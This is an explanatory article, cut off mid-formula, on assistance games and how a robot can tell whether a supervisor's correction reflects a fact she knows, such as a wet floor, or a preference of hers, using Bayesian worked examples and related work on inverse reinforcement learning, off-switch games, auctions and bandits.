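# What the Human Knows and What the Human Wants: Interpreting Corrections and Orders in Assistance Games

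## Assistance games and the two things a human may know

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a person without fully knowing what she wants. "Robot" here means any automated assistant, with or without a body, such as a desktop program that guesses which folder its user is looking for. The human and the robot share one measure of success, the human's own, but only she knows what it is, so the robot has to work it out from what she does. Researchers in artificial intelligence use these games to study how a machine could pursue what people want when nobody can write that down in advance.

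Suppose a delivery robot is about to turn into a short corridor, and its supervisor sends it the long way round. She may have seen that the floor is wet, which the robot cannot see from where it stands. Or the floor may be dry, and she may not want the robot in that corridor. Her action is the same in both cases, but the robot should return to the short corridor once the floor dries only if the wet floor was her reason. If she wants the robot kept out, it should keep taking the long way.

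She has two kinds of private information. World knowledge is about the facts of the situation, here the floor, and preference knowledge is about her own goal, here where she wants the robot. Early assistance games modeled only preference knowledge.

### The parts of the model

The world state s is everything about the situation apart from anyone's wants, such as where the robot is, what it carries and whether the floor is wet. At each step the human takes an action aᴴ and the robot takes an action aᴿ, and the world moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) scores how good each step is according to the human, and the reward parameter θ specifies what she wants. In a toy problem from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), θ is one number between 0 and 1 that sets how much she cares about paperclips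 relative to staples. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which builds an assistant for the video game Minecraft, θ is the complete plan of a house, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans.

Since r depends on both s and θ, a trip down the short corridor can score badly because the floor is wet and she dislikes broken deliveries, or because the floor is dry but she dislikes robots there.

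A party observes the state only partially when what it sees, its observation o, leaves more than one state possible. It then holds a belief, which is a probability for each possibility. The robot is in this position about the floor. About θ it has no observation at all, only her behaviour as evidence, and it turns that evidence into a new belief by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | aᴴ) = P(aᴴ | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(aᴴ | θ′) · P(θ′)

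P(θ) is the prior, the probability that the robot gave to θ before she acted. P(aᴴ | θ) is the likelihood, the probability that a person who wants θ would act as she did. Dividing by the sum over every possible value θ′ makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

In the paperclip problem, the human can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot starts out considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally probable, where a low θ means that she prefers staples. Suppose she makes two staples if and only if θ is below one third. When the robot sees two staples, the likelihood is one for every θ below one third and zero for the rest, so its new belief is uniform from 0 to one third.

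All the assumptions about the human enter through the likelihood. It depends on her whole policy, the rule for how she acts in every case, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. In its formulation, both players know the prior, so the human can also compute what the robot will believe after each action she might take.

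### A human who sometimes errs

To fill in the likelihood the robot needs a rule for how people choose. A rule on which she always takes the best action is brittle: a single slip on her part would give her true θ a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence could bring it back. The usual choice is the noisily rational human, who takes better actions more often than worse ones:

P(aᴴ | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, aᴴ; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

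Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect after taking action a in state s if θ is what she wants, and the sum is over all the actions available to her. The parameter β controls her errors. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she comes closer to always picking the best action. Choosing between two actions that differ in Q by 2, she picks the better one about 88 per cent of the time at β = 1 and about 99.8 per cent at β = 3. β appears only multiplied by Q, so we cannot determine the two separately from her choices, because she behaves exactly the same if β doubles and every reward halves.

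Computer scientists also call this the softmax or Boltzmann rule. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, say it is widely used in psychology, economics and AI. They assume that a person's reward is, on average, within a fixed margin of the best possible, and derive the rule as the distribution that assumes the least beyond that. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives it from the axioms that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other actions are available, and that better actions are more probable. With three or more actions, only the softmax rule satisfies both.

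The axioms give weaker support for modelling a supervisor than they may seem to. Pitis uses them to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose, and doesn't claim that people obey them. A person deciding whether to interrupt a robot often has only two actions, and in that case any rule whose odds rise with the difference in value satisfies them. The axioms' requirement on the odds also gives poor results when options resemble each other. Two routes of equal worth get half the probability each, but if a modeller lists one of them twice, as two nearly identical options, the rule gives that route two thirds.

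Other researchers have loosened the rule. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models, in which a person picks the best option after random noise has shifted the value of each. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) keeps the formula, which it still calls the standard model, but varies β according to how reliable each human judgement is likely to be.

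### From watching to helping: the game with one secret

Inferring what people want from their behaviour is older than assistance games. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes someone's behaviour and tries to find a reward function that would make it optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of reward functions that fit a given behaviour. There are generally many such functions, so Ramachandran and Amir (2007) had the learner assign a probability to each instead of choosing one.

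A learner of this kind only watches, whereas *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) lets it act too. In the paper's hidden-goal model, a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and she and an assistant take turns acting until they reach it. The assistant sees the world and her actions but not the goal. Fern and colleagues assumed a fully visible world "for simplicity" and noted that this assumption could be relaxed. They also treated the person as a fixed part of the environment, with a policy that does not adjust to being helped.

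In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player in a two-player game where the robot's payoff is exactly the human's reward. This removes a confusion in plain inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning should learn that she wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither aim is part of the game's definition.

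The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from a distribution that both parties know. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both see the current state s, act, and see what the other did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ "the only private information" in the game.

Whether the floor is wet is part of s, which both parties see, so the game cannot represent a supervisor who knows about a puddle when the robot does not. If she orders a detour around a floor that the robot takes to be dry, the robot can attribute the order only to θ or to noise in her choices.

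Planning is notoriously hard when two partners each gather private observations, because each must reason about everything the other may have seen. Restricting the private information to θ makes the problem exponentially easier, because the partners can then act optimally using only the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

Later work has often kept the restriction, sometimes harmlessly. In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, both players see the blocks, and only the plan of the house is hidden from the assistant. When the assistant builds the walls too tall and the human breaks one block, the assistant infers the correct height and breaks the other excess blocks. This inference is right in this game because the human knows nothing about the blocks that the assistant doesn't. With a simulated human partner, the assistant contributed about 27 per cent of the house and cut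 the partner's building actions from about 200 to 158.

Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption in a general method for learning from people, where it is less safe. They treat someone who switches a robot off as choosing between letting it carry on and having it stop where it is. Under their method, the robot should conclude that she prefers the stop, and so that what it was about to do has a very low reward. If she switched it off because she saw a puddle in the corridor, the robot would learn to avoid the corridor even after the puddle was gone.

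### The game with room for a second secret

The remedy is to let each party see the state imperfectly. Shah and colleagues had allowed for this in a definition of 2020 without exploring what followed from it, and Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, took up the question. A partially observable assistance game is a list of items:

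M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, {Ωᴴ, Ωᴿ}, O, P₀, γ⟩

| Item | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible world states | The robot's position and load; floor wet or dry |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to human and robot | She can redirect it or let it go; it can take either route |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Where the robot ends up, and whether it slips |
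| Θ | The possible reward parameters; only the human sees the true one | She minds robots in that corridor, or she does not |
| r | The shared reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | Quick delivery, unbroken goods, and her wishes about the corridor |
| Ωᴴ, Ωᴿ | The observations each party can receive | Her view of the floor; the robot's camera image |
| O | The probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions | She sees the puddle; the robot's image is the same wet or dry |
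| P₀ | The probability of each starting state together with each θ | How common wet floors are, and how common such wishes |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1 | How much a later delivery counts beside a present one |

Only Ωᴴ, Ωᴿ and O are new. If both parties' observations always reveal s, the game reduces to the 2016 version. Otherwise, the human can have two kinds of private information, θ and whatever she learns about s from her observations that the robot does not learn from its own. The robot can also have private information about s, and both can gain more during play.

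The robot's belief now has to cover what she has seen and what she wants together:

P(oᴴ, θ | aᴴ, oᴿ) ∝ P(aᴴ | oᴴ, θ) · P(oᴴ, θ | oᴿ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the final term is what the robot believed from its own observation before she acted. The only change to the choice rule is that Q becomes the total reward she can expect given oᴴ, because she has only evidence about the true state. The robot must now update its belief about two unknowns from a single action.

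The line between s and θ is partly a modelling convention. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies a robot that can let a human shut it down, includes θ in the state and in what the human observes, then shows how to write the same game with θ kept separate. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use a single quantity that only the human sees and that may change every round. They describe it both as a latent state of the world and as the human's preference.

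The puddle fits poorly into θ in the 2016 game, where θ never changes, the human learns it once at the start, and the robot never observes it. A puddle dries, she may come across it in the middle of the day, and the robot will see it on getting close enough. The partially observable game can express all of this, but the robot still needs a separate test to tell whether her behaviour reflects something she wants or a fact she knows.

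### Best responses and optimal pairs

We can judge how well a robot plays by two standards. Let πᴴ be the human's policy and πᴿ the robot's. Each policy selects actions based on what that party has seen and done so far, and the human's policy also depends on θ. The value of a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

A best response is the policy with the highest value when the other party's policy stays fixed. In the paperclip problem, the robot moves after the human and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If the human makes two staples, the robot's average estimate of θ is one sixth. Its best response is then to make 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for 50 of each and 15 for 90 paperclips. If she had instead made one of each, with a policy of doing so when θ is in the middle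 third, the average would be one half, and 50 of each (worth 50) would beat 90 of either (worth 45).

An optimal policy pair has the highest value of all pairs. Each policy in it is a best response to the other, but two policies can be best responses to each other without being optimal. For example, the supervisor may never use a hand signal because the robot ignores it, while the robot ignores it because she never means anything by it. Neither gains by changing alone, but they would do better with a signal that both understood.

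Finding the optimal pair is hard even when each game lasts a single exchange. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues count some 268 million possible pairs in a game with only ten possible wants and four actions for each party. They prove that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of the best pair's reward over many rounds. They also give algorithms that approach that figure.

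The optimal pair also assumes an agreement that real partners seldom have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this pair as the best the human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. A game may have several optimal pairs with different conventions, and a robot that follows one while the supervisor follows another can do badly. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem by training their assistant as a best response to a fixed model of the human, which they built by imitating people's play. The assistant's performance then depends on how well the model captures why people act as they do.

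## What separates private facts from private preferences

A robot that will make only one decision does not need to know whether its supervisor sent it the long way round because she saw a puddle in the short corridor or because she dislikes robots there. Either way, her order is evidence that the short corridor is a bad choice now. Such a robot does not need to distinguish her knowledge of the world from her knowledge of her own preferences, and game theorists have known since the 1960s how to model both in the same way.

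### One hidden type

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) studies games whose players do not fully know the rules. They may not know which physical outcome follows from their choices, for example because the floor might be wet, or how much some player values each outcome, for example because a supervisor might dislike robots. Since a player's payoff is the value to her of whatever outcome occurs, Harsanyi treated both as ignorance of the payoff function, which turns everyone's choices into a number for each player.

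Harsanyi then combined everything a player privately knows into a single "type". A player's type covers what affects her payoff, including facts about her surroundings, and her beliefs about the other players. The game begins with a random draw that assigns each player a type. Everyone knows the probabilities, but each player sees only her own type. Players therefore don't have to work through an endless series of guesses about each other's guesses. In an assistance game, the human's type would include both θ, which describes her preferences, and whatever she has seen of the state.

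*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that can act, shut itself down or let a human decide. A chance move sets the utility of the action, which the human sees but the robot does not. The game does not specify why the utility is high or low.

In the corridor example, suppose the short route is worth 2 on a good day and −4 on a bad one, and the robot gives a bad day a probability of 0.3. Going ahead is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 on average, and staying put is worth 0. If the robot waits for a supervisor who never makes mistakes, she stops it only on bad days, and the average is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. These figures are the same whether "bad" means that the floor is wet or that she wants no robots there, so in both cases the robot should let her decide.

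Suppose there are two types of supervisor, one who has seen a puddle and one who dislikes robots in the corridor, and every combination of actions has the same expected reward for both. A noisily rational human chooses on expected rewards alone, so both types give each order with the same probability, and no order can shift the robot's belief from one type towards the other. The robot also loses nothing by failing to tell them apart, since each of its actions has the same expected reward with either. This holds if the robot makes no observation that bears on only one of the two explanations and the game ends after this round.

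### What a second decision changes

Suppose the robot faces the corridor again the next day, with the supervisor away. The floor is wet on 30 per cent of days, independently of the day before. If she stopped the robot because of a puddle, the short route's expected value is back to 0.2 and the robot should take it. If she stopped it because she dislikes robots there, the value is still −4. A robot that stored only −4 would avoid the route in both cases.

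In principle, a defender of the single type can extend it to also list the payoffs for every future day, since a long game is still a game. But to fill in the list, the robot has to know which payoffs change when the floor dries and which stay the same, and the single type was supposed to make that distinction unnecessary.

How long a piece of information stays true is only a rough guide to whether it is a fact or a preference. The corridor's low ceiling will still be there after the supervisor retires, while her wish to keep the corridor clear may end when this afternoon's visitors leave.

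After a correction, the robot should also generalize facts and preferences differently. It should apply a fact to other people in the same place, and a preference to other places where the same person is in charge. A wet floor matters to the porter with a trolley and to a robot working for a different supervisor, but it has no bearing on the corridor upstairs. If the supervisor who made the correction dislikes robots, her dislike may well extend to the corridor upstairs, and to the cleaning robot as much as the delivery robot, but the porter can ignore it.

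The robot can also check the floor by driving closer, pointing a camera at the tiles or asking the robot that passed through a minute ago. It cannot inspect her wishes in this way, but what it finds can be evidence about them. If it finds the floor dry and has no reason to think the floor was wet earlier, a dislike of robots becomes a more likely explanation for the detour.

Finally, the human and the robot may disagree. Suppose the supervisor reports that the floor is wet, but the robot's sensor indicates that it is dry. She is right 90% of the time, the sensor is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the initial probability that the floor is wet is 0.3, Bayes' rule gives about 0.17 after both reports, so the robot should believe that the floor is probably dry. Her report is evidence about the floor, and more reliable evidence can outweigh it. If they instead disagree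 about whether she wants robots in the corridor, no sensor can outweigh her, because her preferences define the shared reward. The robot may still misread her, or she may make a mistake in giving the order, but then the robot needs better evidence about her.

### What will happen and how much it is worth

The two kinds of knowledge can be kept apart in the mathematics by writing the payoff of an action as a product:

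f(θ, ω) = ⟨O_ω, R_θ⟩ = Σ O_ω(o) · R_θ(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. O_ω(o) is the probability of outcome o if the relevant facts are ω, and R_θ(o) is how much that outcome is worth to someone who wants θ. The formula keeps separate the two functions that Harsanyi merged. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses it for a game in which the robot, not the human, knows ω.

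Let a trip down the short corridor have two outcomes, goods intact or goods broken. On a dry floor the chances are 0.9 and 0.1, and on a wet floor 0.6 and 0.4. Intact goods are worth 10. A supervisor who minds breakage a little puts broken goods at −10, and one who minds it a lot puts them at −70. On a wet floor, the trip is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 to the supervisor who minds a little. The other values follow in the same way:

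| | Minds breakage a little | Minds breakage a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 8 | 2 |
| Wet floor | 2 | −22 |

If the long way round is worth 5 to everyone, a supervisor who knows the state of the floor will order the detour in every case except the one where the short corridor is worth 8. In two of the cases the short corridor is worth 2, and the robot can't tell them apart in a single round. Once somebody mops the floor, the value in the wet case rises from 2 to 8, and the robot should go back to the short corridor. In the other case the floor was already dry, so the value stays at 2. The cases also differ if a new supervisor takes over, since she has her own R_θ but the floor stays the same.

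The factoring depends on how finely the modeller describes outcomes. If the only outcomes are "intact" and "broken", no choice of R_θ can express a dislike of robots in the corridor, so the list must also include whether the robot went through it. If the only outcomes are "took the short corridor" and "took the long way", the modeller can represent the danger of slipping only as a lower value for taking the short corridor, so the puddle looks like one of her preferences.

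### A test for orders

The factored payoff suggests testing any order by asking whether she would still want it if she had the relevant facts. The test is to hold R_θ fixed, replace her beliefs about ω with the truth, and see whether her choice changes. Someone who orders a detour around a floor she wrongly believes is wet would not want it if she knew the floor was dry. The order came from a mistaken belief, so the robot should learn nothing from it about where she wants robots to go.

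Suppose a woman orders a robot to take a detour instead of a short corridor, and she is right that the corridor has a puddle. She would still want the detour if she knew all the facts, but the same would be true if she disliked robots in the corridor. To tell these reasons apart, the robot needs to know whether she would want the detour if the floor were dry and she knew it. If she would then choose the short corridor, her reason was the puddle. The robot can't learn what she would want in either case from a single order, but it can ask her, wait for a dry day, or estimate the answer from what most people want.

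### Private and common values

Auction theorists have long worked with a similar distinction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives dinner with a celebrity as an example of a private value, because its worth to one bidder does not depend on what the others think of it. A raw diamond has a common value for the dealers who bid on it, because each will cut and resell it for about the same amount, and they differ only in how well they have judged the stone. A house has both kinds of value, since a buyer cares about the floor plan and the resale price.

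Haile, Hong and Shum (2003), in *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values at First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*, define values as private if learning everyone else's information would not change a bidder's estimate of the object's worth, and as common if favourable information held by others would raise it. In the corridor, the equivalent test is whether the robot's sensor reading would change how much the short route is worth to the human. A reading of the floor would change it if she is worried about puddles, but nothing the robot has seen would change it if she simply wants no robots there.

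The classification depends on whether buyers will resell what they buy. Rasmusen's (2006) textbook chapter *Auctions* treats antique chairs as a private-value sale only when the buyers will not resell them. If resale is easy, a chair's worth to one bidder depends on what others would pay for it.

A private value can be a fact rather than a preference. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences counts an energy company's cost of extracting gas as a private value, because it depends on the company's own technology. The cost is private because it matters to only one bidder. The distinction between private and common values in auctions therefore matches the difference between facts and wishes only when the facts matter to more than one person.

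The economists also encountered the equivalence that holds for a single round. As Haile and colleagues recount, Laffont and Vuong pointed out in 1996 that any common-values model predicts the same bids as some private-values model, so no one could tell from bids alone which kind of auction produced them. Haile and colleagues addressed this by comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders.

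Haile and colleagues' method uses the winner's curse. The dealer who wins the diamond is the one who judged it most favourably, so she has probably overestimated its value, and probably by more when there are ten bidders than when there are three. A careful bidder therefore lowers her estimate as the number of bidders grows, while a bidder with a private value has no reason to. Competition also changes how aggressively people bid, so the size of the bids alone doesn't show whether bidders are making this adjustment. Haile and colleagues therefore assumed that bidders play an equilibrium and worked back from each bid to the estimate behind it.

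They applied the tests to timber sales by the US Forest Service. For sales at a price per unit of timber, which economists often take to be private-value auctions, they consistently found no evidence of common values. For lump-sum sales, where common values had seemed more likely, the evidence was mixed. A robot could use the same approach with its supervisor, comparing what she does on wet and dry days. It would need a model of how she chooses, just as the economists needed a model of how people bid.

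### Three hard cases

A woman tells a kitchen robot never to serve her peanuts, because she is allergic. Her allergy is a fact, even though it lasts for years, concerns nobody else and affects tonight's menu just as a dislike would. A doctor can test for it, and she may be wrong about it, for example if she outgrew a childhood allergy without noticing. If she learned that peanuts were harmless to her, she might be glad to eat them. If she only disliked peanuts, the robot could use a pan that had held them or leave them on the side of her plate, but an allergy rules out both. A robot with a coarse list of outcomes, containing only "ate peanuts" and "did not", will treat the allergy as a preference. Adding "fell ill" to the list lets the robot treat it as a fact.

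In the next case the supervisor says that she dislikes having robots in the short corridor. Her dislike is sincere, but it comes from a belief that the noise disturbs patients in the rooms along it, and the hospital moved those patients to another building last month. Any model that learns from her behaviour would treat the dislike as a preference. It fails the test, though, because she would no longer want the robots kept out if she knew about the move. A robot that knows about the move should tell her, which takes little effort and lets her decide for herself. She may still prefer an empty corridor, but then her preference would no longer depend on the patients.

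The robot should be slow to decide this case on its own. If it is sure enough of its own facts, almost any order will look to it like the result of a false belief, and if it freely reclassified orders on that basis, it would be taking over a question on which she is the authority. The robot can establish that the patients have moved, but it can only predict that her dislike will disappear when she finds out.

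The remaining case comes from experiments on teaching by demonstration, in which a teacher walks across a grid of coloured tiles to show a learner which colours are dangerous. By the criteria above, the teacher's knowledge of the colours is world knowledge. Anyone who steps on a dangerous tile loses points, including the learner, who could discover the danger that way, and a teacher who misremembered the colours would be wrong. Researchers usually write the danger into the reward function, however, so in the notation the teacher knows θ.

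The notation does little harm as long as the colours keep their meaning and the learner faces the same grid as the teacher, because the situation is then still effectively the single round that Harsanyi's argument covers. The notation would mislead someone who applied the result to a household robot. The learner should avoid the dangerous tiles because they are dangerous for it too, but a robot that sees someone avoid peanuts should not conclude that peanuts are bad for robots or for the other guests.

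### When she is still finding out what she likes

So far the human has known her own θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. In a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial, a player repeatedly chooses among options called arms, after the levers of slot machines. Each arm gives random rewards around an average that the player does not know. In the assistive version, θ describes the arms' rewards, and neither party knows it at the start. Each round, the human suggests an arm based on all the pulls and rewards so far. The robot sees the suggestion and pulls that arm or a different one. The human then sees which arm it pulled and gets the reward, which the robot never sees. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

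At any moment, the human's private knowledge is a record of outcomes. Like typical world knowledge, it comes from observation, it grows, and she can draw the wrong conclusion from it. But it records what she enjoyed, which the robot has no sensor to detect.

Chan and colleagues compare a human who is still learning which arm is best with one who already knows but occasionally slips. With the human who knows, a robot that pulls whichever arm she has suggested most often keeps its expected total regret below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. With a learner, the same robot can do badly. Suppose she tries a new coffee once, gets a bad cup and goes back to her usual one. The robot mistakes her requests for a settled taste and serves the usual coffee from then on, so she never has the second cup of the new coffee that would have changed her mind. Chan and colleagues prove that in some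 games this pair keeps losing a positive amount per round forever.

The robot can remedy this by doing some of the exploring for her. If she suggests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other, the robot can try every arm at longer and longer intervals and otherwise pull the one she suggests most. Average regret per round then approaches zero.

A human who learns better on her own is not always easier for a robot to help. Suppose a human repeats an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss. Alone, she never settles on one arm, and her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But when each pull either wins or loses, her next suggestion shows the robot whether the last pull won. The robot then knows as much as she does and can play as well as if it had received the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, the human and robot together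 had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone.

How well the robot can do depends on how much the human's suggestions reveal. For the robot to choose a wrong arm with probability at most f, the suggestions up to that point must carry at least (1 − f) · log₂ N − 1 bits about which of the N arms is best. With four arms and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 of the 2 bits needed to identify the best arm outright. Across a dozen simulated strategies, those that revealed more in the first five rounds tended to have lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

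Chan and colleagues also trained robots on the assumption that the human already knew what she liked. For four of the five kinds of learner, these robots left her worse off than no help. For three of the five, the robot's estimate of the payouts was worse after only five suggestions than at the start. All the humans were simple programs, and the payouts never depended on the situation, so the size of the harm to real people is unknown. But the reason for the harm should apply to them too. Someone's first request is weaker evidence of what she wants than her fiftieth, and a model in which she knows a fixed θ from the outset counts them equally.

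### When there may be nothing to find out

A more radical objection from AI safety researchers is that people often have no complete θ, known or unknown. A person has partial pictures of the world that cover ordinary situations, with clear preferences inside each. Her true reward function, if she has one, would have to come from a process that combines these pictures and settles their conflicts.

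Suppose an assistant asks a man what he really wants. He answers "money", and when it asks whether he is sure, he says yes. If the assistant assumes he knows his own reward function, it will try to make him as rich as possible, with bad results. If it instead treats his answer as a simplification that works in the situations he is used to, it should ask about situations in which he would have money without the things that usually accompany it. For example, it could ask whether he would want a fortune if he could buy nothing with it and everyone despised him. Modeling him as noisily rational does not by itself lead the assistant to ask such questions, because in that model a second "yes" to the same question only makes it more certain of his answer.

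The objection goes beyond what the bandit covers. The coffee drinker has a taste that she has not discovered yet, and enough cups will reveal it. But the man may never have formed a view on being rich and despised, in which case the question makes him form one. That view may depend on the order of the assistant's questions and how it describes the alternatives.

This does not affect the factual half of the distinction, since the floor is wet or dry whatever anyone wants. The test for orders still works in some cases. The supervisor who sent the robot round the puddle would choose the short corridor on a dry day however one asked her, and most everyday orders are probably like this. For the man and his money, "would he still want this if he had the facts?" may have several answers, depending on which facts he considers first. He is still the authority on what he wants, in the sense that no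 measurement the assistant could make would show him to be wrong. But he may change his first answer, and an assistant that chooses the questions has some influence over his final one.

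## Reading a correction under each hypothesis

If the supervisor's preferences are fixed and the floor is either wet or dry, the robot can calculate the probability of each explanation for a detour. Suppose the short corridor is wet on 10 per cent of days, fewer than in the earlier example, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.10 that its supervisor dislikes robots there. Suppose also that the two are independent. If the corridor is wet, she dislikes robots there, or both, she sends the robot the long way with probability 0.9. Otherwise she does so with probability 0.05, because she sometimes mistakes one robot for another.

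| | Probability beforehand | Chance that she corrects | Product | Probability after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor only | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.38 |
| Dislike only | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.0405 | 0.19 |

The last column shows each product divided by their sum, 0.2115. Adding the two rows that contain each reason gives a probability of about 0.43 for both a wet floor and a dislike. The robot has learned a good deal from the correction, since the probability that nothing is wrong has dropped from 0.81 to 0.19, but the two reasons are still equally likely.

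The two explanations remain equally probable after the correction only because they were equally probable before it. If the robot had given a dislike a probability of 0.01, a wet floor alone would have been eleven times as probable as a dislike alone, both before and after the correction. A robot that attributes every correction to a wish is therefore relying on its prior, as is one that attributes every correction to a hazard. The correction itself can favour one reason only if the human is more likely to correct the robot for that reason, for instance if she always mentions a puddle but is often too polite to mention a dislike.

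### Looking, waiting and asking

The two reasons were independent before the correction but not after it. If they were still independent, the chance that both hold would be 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.18, but the table gives 0.04. Either reason alone accounts for the correction, so evidence for one makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away.

If the robot drives up to the corridor and finds the floor wet, the probability of a dislike falls back to its initial value of 0.10. If it finds the floor dry, the correction must have come from a dislike or a slip, and the probability of a dislike rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 0.67.

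The wet floor explains the correction away completely only because she would have corrected the robot just as often whether or not she disliked robots there. Suppose the puddle is so small that she would stop the robot for it only half the time, but nine times in ten if she also disliked robots there. The probability of a dislike then falls only to 0.17. The robot also has to see the floor as it was when she acted. If half of all puddles dry up before the robot gets there, a dry floor raises the probability of a dislike to 0.51 instead of 0.67.

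If the robot cannot check the floor, it can wait and learn from her response the next morning. Suppose the floor's condition each day is independent of the day before, and the robot turns towards the short corridor again while she watches. She corrects it with probability 0.9 if she dislikes robots there, and with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135 if she doesn't. A second correction raises the probability that she dislikes robots there from 0.43 to about 0.83, and no correction lowers it to about 0.08.

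This works because her dislike lasts overnight and the puddle does not. If a leaking roof kept the floor wet all week, a second correction would raise the probability of each explanation to 0.52 and wouldn't help the robot tell them apart. The robot also has to give her something to correct. If it takes the long way every day to be safe, it learns nothing from her silence and the probability stays at 0.43. The assistant that never served the second cup of the new coffee had a similar problem.

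The robot can also ask, and the wording matters. Asking "Is the floor wet?" would tell it no more than looking would. "Would you want me to use this corridor on a dry day?" is directly about her preference. If she answers that question correctly 95 per cent of the time, the probability of a dislike moves to 0.93 or 0.04, which is better than waiting a second day. "Why did you stop me?" is more open. Suppose she gives a true reason, choosing at random if she has two. If she mentions the floor, the probability of a dislike drops to 0.05, below its starting point, because someone who disliked robots there might have mentioned that instead.

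### Now, tomorrow and upstairs

The robot can use these probabilities to decide whether to take the short corridor. As before, the short corridor is worth 2 on a good trip and −4 on a bad one, and avoiding it is worth 0. A trip is bad if the floor is wet or she dislikes robots there. If p is the probability of a bad trip, the short corridor is worth 2 − 6p on average, so the robot should use it only when p is below one third.

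Tomorrow the robot will travel alone and will not see the floor until it is too late. It also has deliveries in the corridor upstairs, which the same supervisor runs. That corridor is wet on 10 per cent of days, independently of the one downstairs. Suppose that she dislikes robots upstairs with probability 0.6 if she dislikes them downstairs, and that the overall probability that she dislikes them upstairs is also 0.10. The table gives the expected value of using each corridor.

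| What the robot has learned | Chance she dislikes robots here | Short corridor now | Short corridor tomorrow | Corridor upstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that she corrected it | 0.43 | −2.9 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| The floor was wet | 0.10 | −4.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The floor was dry | 0.67 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| She wants robots kept out | 1 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −1.8 |
| She does not mind robots | 0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

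Every entry for "now" is negative, so the robot can take the long way without first working out her reason. The short corridor is worth using again tomorrow only if the floor is wet today.

The first row is for a robot that does nothing to find out. It avoids the short corridor tomorrow and, by a narrow margin, also decides to avoid the corridor upstairs, which she has never mentioned. With probability 0.57 she has no objection to robots, and the robot then loses deliveries needlessly.

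These losses determine the value of asking. If the robot asks whether she minds and she answers truthfully, it uses the short corridor tomorrow only if she doesn't mind, which is worth 0.57 × 1.4, or 0.80 on average. Looking at the floor today is worth 0.37, since it helps only if the floor turns out to be wet. If the robot does neither, it gets 0. Asking is worthwhile for even a single later trip if the question lowers her utility by less than 0.8, and she needs to answer it only once.

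### Robots that learn a wish from every push

Most robots built to learn from corrections consider only one of the two explanations. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug down to a table beside a person, who can push the arm while it moves. Traditional controllers treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then resumes its old path when the person lets go, so she has to push it again on the next trip.

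Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence about θ. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the path, such as the mug's height above the table, and θ is the list of weights. First the robot spreads the push along its planned path ξᴿ to get a smoothly bent path ξᴴ, which it takes to be the path she would prefer. It then compares the feature totals Φ of the two paths and shifts its estimate of the weights:

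θ̂_new = θ̂ + α · [Φ(ξᴴ) − Φ(ξᴿ)]

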